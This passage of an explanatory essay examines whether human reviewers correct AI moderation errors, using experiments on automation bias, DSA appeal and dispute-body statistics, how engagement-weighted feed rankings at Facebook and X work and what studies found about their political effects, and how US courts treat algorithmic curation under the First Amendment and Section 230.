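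If the model made fewer mistakes than human reviewers in every group, and its mistakes were no more clustered than theirs, its defenders would be right about accuracy. If it made fewer mistakes on average but kept silencing the same people, the company would know whose posts to leave to human reviewers until it had fixed the model.

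## Does human review correct the machine?

Leaving some users' posts to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers catch the model's mistakes. The same is true of the legal right to human review and of Meta's promise that people will decide appeals over disabled accounts.

Suppose the reporter appeals against the removal of her screenshot. The reviewer reads the caption and thinks the post is fine, then sees the software's score of 0.96 and upholds the removal. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, known from fields such as aviation. People follow a machine's bad advice, as this reviewer did, and they overlook problems that the machine fails to flag. In moderation, these errors let wrongful removals stand and violations go unnoticed.

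People can also trust software too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it did better than humans. A reviewer who distrusts the software in this way might restore real threats that it had removed.

### Green's objection

Ben Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the evidence shows people cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green thinks that requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this, because such rules still depend on people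 being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong.

He would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then give the public a say. Under the same rule, a platform would have to show that its reviewers catch the model's mistakes before relying on human review as a safeguard.

In Michigan's benefit-fraud system, nearly half of the accusations were still wrong after human review, which is consistent with Green's argument. Evidence from platforms is needed to tell whether their reviewers do better.

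### When the AI gives bad advice

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested 450 people in Germany on a task close to moderation. Each person saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal ones under the right provision of German criminal law. One group worked without help. A second saw a single provision suggested by AI, with a short reason. A third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both AI groups, the researchers made the advice right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

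| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second is far too large for that. Plausible mistakes, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech, did the most damage. People noticed irrelevant suggestions more easily.

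If both differences are real, the better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. The single suggestion produces more right answers overall if the AI is wrong in fewer than about one case in seven. Above that rate, showing reviewers the arguments for both sides works better. The AI is probably wrong more often in appealed cases than on ordinary posts, so seeing both sides would help reviewers more with appeals.

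The participants were ordinary users, and trained moderators might do better. The researchers also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence of how well people protect innocent authors. People who saw the arguments gave no better written reasons for their reports than people who had worked without AI.

In a larger experiment on a different task, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

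Checking emissions data is very different from judging a threat, but the result suggests that the design of the reviewer's screen is worth examining. If she can uphold a removal with one click but has to write a justification to reverse it, the platform has made it easier to agree with the software than to overrule it.

Human review may also leave in place the clustered mistakes that make relying on a single model dangerous. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study of text labelling, in which the errors remaining after people corrected a program's labels were more systematic than the errors people made when labelling from scratch. If reviewers tend to accept the model's errors on a dialect, speakers of that dialect will lose their appeals too.

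There is less evidence on moderators themselves. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research finding that moderators rely too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and end up making judgements very similar to the AI's.

### Deciding in advance where a model may act

People can also judge a model before it acts. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people choose the kinds of comments on which a model could be trusted. The method has three steps:

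1. A person searches real comments for a word and looks at how the model labels the results.
2. If the model seems to judge comments with that word well, she adds the word to a list.
3. Once in use, the model acts only on comments that contain a listed word and that it considers toxic. Other comments can go to a reviewer or a different model, though in the experiment nothing happened to them.

In an invented example, 1,000 comments contain the word "idiot" and 300 of them are abusive. A filter that removed every comment with the word would be right 30% of the time. If the model flags 280 of these comments and 250 of those are abusive, removing only the flagged comments would be right 89% of the time.

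Lai and colleagues tested this with 240 crowdworkers, most of whom knew little about moderation. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the researchers had trained the model on, and half with Reddit comments, which the model had not been trained on. In each group, some people chose words for the model and others wrote an ordinary word filter.

On both sites, the model was significantly more precise when it acted only within people's rules than when it worked alone. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat the word filters. People there could delegate comments containing "you", because the model was good at telling a personal attack from ordinary use. On Reddit, where the model was much weaker, the combination did no better than the filters. Participants who saw a list of the words the model relied on most wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their rules were worse, apparently because the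 list led them to choose swear words that people there often use harmlessly.

Raising the threshold would not have made the model reliable on Reddit. Even when it flagged only comments scoring above 0.93, just 58% of them were toxic. The researchers had also tried a version of the model in a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to turn it off because it flagged too many innocent comments.

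The reporter's post scored 0.96, which would have passed almost any threshold, but a policy team that had checked how the model handled screenshots of messages might have barred it from removing them. However, the fewer kinds of posts a platform delegates to the model, the more work it leaves for reviewers or the more violations it misses.

### Second opinions from language models

A team using a language model could describe the off-limits posts in a sentence instead of listing words. But the model would then have to recognise those posts, and the model that removed the screenshot had already missed an exception written in plain language.

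Newer proposals mostly divide the work differently. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research review, describes a scheme in which language models decide easy cases themselves and give human experts reasons in hard ones. It notes that the models can give inconsistent verdicts but are good at picking out the problematic part of a text. Sekwenz and colleagues' results point to a risk in this scheme, because it was a single suggestion with a reason that misled people.

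*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes several ways to combine human and machine review. In one, a person and a model judge the same post, and if they disagree and the model is confident enough, the post goes to more reviewers. The model can't sway the person if she decides before seeing its answer. This takes more work than having her approve the model's suggestions, because she has to judge every post from scratch.

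### What appeals inside the platforms show

In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems (cited in Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approve whatever the software proposes. An appeal may help reviewers catch mistakes by showing them that somebody disagrees with the software. But platforms can also use software when handling complaints, so human reviewers may not be responsible for every reversal.

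Users probably appeal only a small share of decisions. The largest platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons for the second half of 2025. At that rate, they would file about 2.5 billion in two years, and 165 million appeals would be less than 7% of those decisions. This estimate is rough because the two counts don't cover exactly the same platforms and decisions.

The error rate among appealed moderation decisions can differ from the rate among all decisions. In an invented example, a platform removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal 60 of the removals, and the platform correctly finds that 18 of them, or 30%, were wrong. The error rate for all 1,000 also depends on how many of the 940 unappealed removals were wrong.

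| Wrongful removals among the other 940 | Total wrongful removals | Error rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 5% | 65 | 6.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 300 | 30% | 30% |

People who know they broke no rule have more reason to appeal than spammers do, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But many innocent people don't appeal, because they don't know they can, expect to lose or care too little about the post. Their absence lowers the reversal rate, and so do reviewers who defer more to the software.

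### What the dispute bodies found

The out-of-court bodies certified under the DSA provide evidence from outside the companies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were within its remit, and it made more than 10,200 decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
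| The platform didn't send the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. A default decision doesn't show whether the platform was right.

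Even the 59% comes from an unusual set of cases. About half concerned posts that the platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. Three civil society organisations that were looking for posts that broke the rules submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. For removed posts, which are closer to the reporter's case, the centre disagreed with the platform 52% of the time, in nearly 600 cases. The report doesn't separate decisions by software from decisions by people, so it can't show which made the mistakes.

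The gap is widest for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 disputes about suspensions were within the centre's remit, but it could review fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile. If they found it easier to produce evidence for clearly justified suspensions, the overturn rate for all the disputed suspensions would be higher than 35%. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it can't help people who say Meta falsely accused them of child exploitation.

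Default decisions have become more common. Appeals Centre Europe introduced them because some platforms weren't sharing the content, according to its first *Transparency Report* (2025). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the centre had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it had dealt with by then, but about two-thirds of those reversals were defaults. Defaults therefore made up about half of the centre's decisions, and the share rose to 72% in the second report. Much of the increase probably comes from account suspensions, which the centre began accepting in June 2025.

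User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, reports even higher figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, says it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. They work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success. They also report that in 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision at the start, after receiving the user's explanation. One platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%.

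Users who win a dispute often see no change, because the decisions don't bind the platforms. At TikTok, the final result matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% at Meta. Fewer than 7% of people with complaints about Meta's platforms got what they wanted.

A correction can also take months. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025 and won, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

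### When review can work

Wagner's tests for whether human review is a rubber stamp include whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to overrule the software. She must also have nothing to lose by disagreeing with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that she has to be mentally engaged, which is hard to sustain through a long queue when the machine is usually right. The DSA requires very large platforms to publish some information about most of these conditions, but not what an outsider most needs to know.

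| Condition | What the DSA requires platforms to publish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The median time for settling a complaint | How long a reviewer spends on the case |
| Information | Reviewers' qualifications and language skills | Whether they see the caption, the user's explanation and the software's score |
| Authority to overrule | How many decisions the platform reversed after complaints | Which cases reviewers have to pass to someone else |
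| No penalty for disagreeing | Nothing specific | Whether a reversal takes more work or hurts a reviewer's performance rating |

A platform that settles complaints in a median of two days may leave each one in a queue for almost all that time and give the reviewer only twenty seconds to decide. Publishing the missing facts would have few drawbacks. It could reveal some of the company's methods to spammers, but knowing that reviewers can read captions, for example, probably wouldn't help them.

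### A test of the reviewers

Even good working conditions don't prove that reviewers catch mistakes. A platform could find out with two random samples.

One sample would consist of removals that nobody appealed. Experts would judge them mixed in with posts the platform had left up, without knowing which were which. If they judged 2,000 removed posts and found that 5% of the removals were wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. At ten minutes each, one expert could judge those 2,000 posts in about 333 hours, or a little over eight working weeks. A second opinion on each would double the time, which is still very little for a company with thousands of reviewers.

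The other sample would consist of appeals. Two ordinary reviewers would judge each one separately, with their usual time and tools, but only one would see the software's verdict and score. Experts would then decide the right answer. The platform should count both the wrongful removals each group of reviewers corrected and the real violations it put back online, because reviewers who restored everything would correct every wrongful removal. Checking whether the two reviewers agree wouldn't be enough because, as Beck and colleagues point out, agreement can make work look better than it is when the same suggestion has influenced everyone.

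If the reviewers who couldn't see the score did much better, the platform could hide it until a reviewer had decided. If both groups missed most of the wrongful removals, hiding the score wouldn't help. The platform would then have to give reviewers more time or information, or stop its software from removing such posts without a person's approval.

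## How far a ranked feed carries its designers' choices

Human review corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices. If a platform leaves the reporter's screenshot up but ranks it so low that hardly anyone sees it, she may conclude that nobody was interested. Her audience depends on the ranking formula and the people who chose the numbers in it.

Users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day, and each of them reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Platforms that depend on advertising want to keep people entertained for as long as possible. Software can't choose which post to show a particular person at a particular moment from that aim alone, so engineers need a score they can calculate for every post.

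### A sum of predictions

A typical ranking model predicts how likely a user is to do certain things with a post, such as liking it or replying. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that its staff have chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + the same for every other action

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

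In an invented example, post A is a neighbour's photo of her new puppy, and post B accuses the mayor of taking bribes. The table gives the model's predictions for one user. The like weight is 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if the reply weight is 1 | Score if the reply weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (puppy) | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| B (accusation) | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.19 |

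The two posts switch order once the reply weight passes 3, though neither author has done anything differently. The predictions differ from user to user, but the weights in this formula are the same for everyone, so an engineer who raises the reply weight from 1 to 5 lifts posts that provoke replies in every feed at once.

Weights can also be negative. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the user will report the accusation, and a report has a weight of −20. This lowers the accusation's score by 0.10, to 0.09, so the puppy ranks higher again.

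Engineers can't check a weight against what users go on to do, as they can with a prediction. Whether a reply should count as much as one like or five depends on what the company wants from its feed, just as a moderation threshold depends on which errors the company would rather make.

### Facebook's points system

From 2017 Facebook's ranking gave each of five new emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") five times the weight of a like, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. In 2018 the company reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions" and had to decide again how much a like or a comment should count. A CNN story carried by KVIA quotes an internal note about how to set these weights through rigorous research "in a little over one month". Staff surveyed tens of thousands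 of users and searched the company's own data. A spokeswoman said Facebook had done a significant amount of research and tested several versions. She denied that the reorganisation was a "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

Surveys can show which interactions people say they value, but not what politicians and publishers will start posting once they notice that comments bring them readers.

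Critics thought it unfair that the Post's headline singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five emoji had the same weight and that the consequences were unintended. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. That is true across all posts, but a feed ranks posts one at a time. If an enraging post got 100 "angry" reactions and no others, they counted as much as 500 likes. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

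### Twitter's published weights

In 2023 Twitter published part of its ranking code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out that many key parameters were missing, but an accompanying file listed some weights. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75.

If a retweet counts as 1 and all other actions are left out, these weights give the puppy a score of 0.32 and the accusation 0.83. Even if the user were certain to like the puppy, it would score only 0.77, so a photo that everybody likes but few people reply to would still rank below an argument.

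The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that platforms often adjust their weights and that Twitter had already updated the file once. This may explain why Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that a reply has up to 27 times the weight of a like, while CSMaP's figures put it at 54 times. The Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want.

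A company can also apply a multiplier to an author. In February 2023 Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk, who owned the company, said such reports were false. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions of the published code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, though that doesn't establish how strong the preference was or how long it lasted. A factor of 1,000 would raise a post's score from 0.001 to 1, above both posts in the example. If Platformer was right, Twitter changed what people saw across the whole platform because its owner wanted it to, and users couldn't tell from their feeds.

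### A ranker that learns its own features

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of X's new algorithm within seven days and to update it monthly. X released it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The new ranker adapts the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. In its notes on the code, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A feature is a fact about a post or user that a ranker uses, such as whether the post contains a photo. Engineers used to pick these facts, but the new model infers what matters from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

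The notes describe how X builds a feed:

1. The software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also searches the rest of X for posts similar to those she has engaged with.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted.
3. The Grok-based model predicts the chance that she will take each of 15 actions, which include liking, replying, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it.
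4. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones.
5. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow.
6. It takes the highest-scoring posts and removes any that are spam, violent or deleted.

The fourth step uses the same formula as before. X's engineers no longer decide whether a photo matters, but they still set the weight given to a reply. They also choose which actions to predict. The 15 predicted actions include clicking "not interested", but nothing records whether a user was glad an hour later to have read a post. Engineers also decide how much of a feed can come from strangers and which posts the filters remove.

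Some technical choices affect the feed too. The model scores each post without considering the other candidates, which keeps scores consistent and lets X store them for reuse. But this means the model can't account for ten high-scoring posts all being about the same murder. The adjustment for repeated authors helps only if one person wrote several of the posts.

X's notes don't give the values of the weights. The company supplies a small trained model that outsiders can run, but it won't necessarily rank posts as the full system does. Wiedemann considers the new code less transparent than it first appears. A reader of the old code could find a line that treated one author differently. If the new model favours some authors or opinions, the preference is hidden in its learned parameters, and it may have come from users' behaviour without anyone at X intending it. Researchers have to examine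 the feeds to detect such a preference.

### What researchers found when they compared feeds

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

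*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's two kinds of feed in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed, then mixed them together and asked the user about every post. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17.

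A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so neither study could isolate the effect of hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, using a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the posts people saw at the start.

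After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down the feeds of one group and adding more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint, reports people's feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw 23% more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare this with about three years of change in American polarisation, though it is only about two degrees out of a hundred. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

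This experiment needed no help from X, so it shows that outsiders can test a feed. But the researchers were also designers, because they chose the eight signs and the cut-off of four, and different choices would have moved different posts.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking in the summer of 2023. The study randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed it. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

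| Outcome | Change when switched on | Change when switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 percentage points | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

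Chance could easily explain all the changes in the last column but none of those in the middle column. The second group was about three times as large as the first, so a lack of participants doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. Neither change to the feed affected which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each side.

The mix of posts in the feeds may explain why opinions moved. Among the first 100 posts in each feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common with the ranking than without it, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

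People also began to follow some of the accounts that the algorithm showed them, especially conservative activists. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The algorithm can therefore still influence what people see after they return to the chronological feed, so a right to choose another feed helps users less if they exercise it after the ranking has changed whom they follow.

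The people who started with a chronological feed had chosen a setting that most users leave alone. They were slightly older than the others, and more likely to be white and to have been to university. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the result, but these people may have reacted differently because of something the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The change in views seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents.

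The experiment also does not show that anyone at X set out to promote conservative opinions. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the ranking already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. The ranked posts in their sample averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for the chronological ones. A formula that rewards popularity could favour one side simply because that side's posts got more reactions. The company would still have chosen the formula, and could change it once the effect became known.

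### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether a study turned ranking on or off. Guess and colleagues only turned ranking off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on political views when they did the same. If Facebook users had already followed accounts that the ranking recommended, switching to a chronological feed would not have made them unfollow those accounts.

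Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in either direction on hostility between the parties, but Piccardi and colleagues did, so these results need another explanation. Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. X's ranking showed people more activists but also about a fifth more entertainment. On Facebook, the chronological feed had fewer insults but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw, and one group saw almost none.

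Timing also matters because feelings can fade. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt straight after reading each post, while Guess and colleagues measured attitudes up to three months into their experiment. In the reranking experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the difference was gone by the final survey.

The studies also cover different platforms and periods. None of them changed the feeds of more than a small share of users, so people had no reason to change what they posted. If politicians have learned that angry posts get replies, they will write more of them, and these will also appear in chronological feeds. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds could then underestimate how much ranking has changed what everybody reads.

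### Do feeds just show what users want?

Companies can reply that a ranker learns from what people do, so a feed full of arguments shows that people like arguments. Some evidence supports this. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Research on the "rabbit holes" that supposedly led YouTube viewers to extreme channels found that many had arrived through subscriptions or links on other sites. In the study by Milli and colleagues, people who were asked whether they wanted to see posts like those shown rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations.

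But they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower than the chronological ones. At least in politics, people respond to different things than they say they want, and the company decides which of the two to reward.

To compare users' feeds with their values, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 to rate the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and had a language model identify these values in posts. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified. People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, but the ranking favoured the posts that matched them less.

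The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the convincing evidence of a mismatch is mainly about Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People tended to like and repost what fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. If a Democrat replies to a post to say that it is nonsense, a formula that gives replies a high weight counts this strongly in the post's favour. She then sees more posts like it, and may argue with those too.

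This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, by 149 people. About 65 of these were replies, if replies made up the same share as they did of engagement overall (6.8%). Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is needed to test the idea. X has replaced its ranker since then and hasn't said how much a reply now counts.

If people wanted the hostile posts, they might also have used X less when those posts disappeared. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant drop in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They could have missed a small drop, though, and even that might cost a company with hundreds of millions of users a lot of money.

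Ranking posts by what people say they want would not be neutral either. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten posts each user most wanted to see out of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from showing users fewer posts by their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers then made a design choice that users had not asked for, breaking ties in favour of posts without such hostility. Users saw much less of it, without seeing more posts from their own side.

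X could test the explanation about replies by giving replies less weight in the ranking for a random group of users and asking them a few weeks later whether they wanted to see the posts in their feeds. If they were no happier with their feeds than everyone else, the company would have a better case that it gives people what they want.

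## Is a machine's choice the company's own act in law?

A company that defends its feed by saying it only gives people what they want is also taking a legal position. American courts may not treat such a feed as the company's own speech, so the company risks losing First Amendment protection for it. If the company instead says the feed expresses its opinions, courts may not treat the feed as other people's content, and the company risks losing its immunity under Section 230.

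The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from interfering with speech, including an editor's choice of what to publish. It doesn't bind private companies, so the reporter couldn't use it to get her screenshot back. But the platform could use the amendment to resist a state law ordering it to restore the post.

Section 230 deals with lawsuits over what users post. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy was legally the publisher of a user's message that an investment firm called defamatory, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards. Services that removed nothing seemed legally safer than those that moderated. Congress responded in 1996 by forbidding courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. As a result, a person libelled in a user's post generally can't sue the platform, although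 they could sue a newspaper that printed the same words in a letter.

But the statute is older than social media. Judges disagree about whether it protects a platform that leaves up a real threat against the reporter and also ranks it high in ten thousand feeds.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

On 1 January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and ISIS claimed responsibility. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives terrorists substantial help. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, removed too little of its content and recommended the rest to likely sympathisers.

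In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms matched any kind of content with users likely to want it and gave ISIS no special treatment. A company is liable for aiding an attack only if it consciously participated in it, and the family had shown hardly any connection between the platforms and this attack.

The decision concerned what counts as aiding terrorism, so it didn't interpret Section 230. The Court held that building and running the recommendation algorithms wasn't enough to make the companies accomplices, but it didn't treat the recommendations as somebody else's act. On the same day, in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a similar case about ISIS videos on YouTube, the Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

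### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of situations the laws covered.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also advised those courts that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their content rules to decide which posts a feed shows and in what order, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. Using algorithms to carry out these choices doesn't remove their First Amendment protection.

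But as Zhao points out in *TikTok After Moody*, the majority declined, in a footnote, to rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, without regard to any independent standards for content.

### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about how the technology might matter. If people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and create an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting without human involvement. She suggested that a feed that automatically shows each user whatever the algorithm predicts she will like might be different.

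Barrett then imagined that a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave its large language model to work out what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with free-speech rights has then made an expressive choice not to spread a particular view. She didn't answer, but she suggested that technology could weaken the link between a removal and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. No other justice joined her concurrence, and it does not bind any court.

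Her question is much less hypothetical now that language models handle a large part of Meta's moderation. A model that applies a long written policy is closer to her example of the candidate than to the one-word instruction, because people have decided what should be removed. The reporter's case falls between the two, because the policy team decided to ban threats but left the model to fill a gap in the exception.

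Companies can reasonably reply that human moderators also fill gaps in their instructions, and courts would hardly treat a moderator's reading of "hateful" as unrelated to the company that employs her. Unlike a model, a moderator is a person with free-speech rights of her own. But if the rights at issue belong to the company's owners, the important question is how much the owners decided before the model was deployed.

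### Anderson v. TikTok

TikTok's algorithm recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves on camera, to a ten-year-old girl named Nylah Anderson. She tried the challenge and died, and her mother sued. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighbouring states, held that Section 230 did not bar her claims over the recommendations. Its reasoning had three steps:

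1. Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that somebody else provides.
2. Under *Moody*, a platform that curates a feed is engaging in its own expression.
3. TikTok's recommendations are therefore its own speech, and Section 230 doesn't cover them.

The judges added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the videos herself. They did not find TikTok liable, and her mother still had to prove her case.

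The Third Circuit's reliance on *Moody* is the weakest step in its reasoning, because the Supreme Court hadn't decided whether feeds based only on users' behaviour are expressive. The Third Circuit thought TikTok's feed went further because, according to the complaint, it also used age and other personal data. But a company can know a viewer's age without expressing an opinion about the video it shows her.

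### Doe v. Meta Platforms

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta, although the judges thought the law protected it too much. Two women from Myanmar's Rohingya minority had filed a proposed class action for at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook helped incite the violence that drove them from their homes. They said that its 2009 algorithm boosted posts that got strong reactions, that hateful posts got them most reliably, and that the people who wrote those posts saw the likes and wrote more.

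On 28 April 2026 the court, which covers California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of the case. Under its earlier decisions, matching users with posts counts as publishing, even if the users never asked for them. The court also held that the algorithm hadn't contributed to what made the posts unlawful, because the women didn't plausibly allege that it treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular ones.

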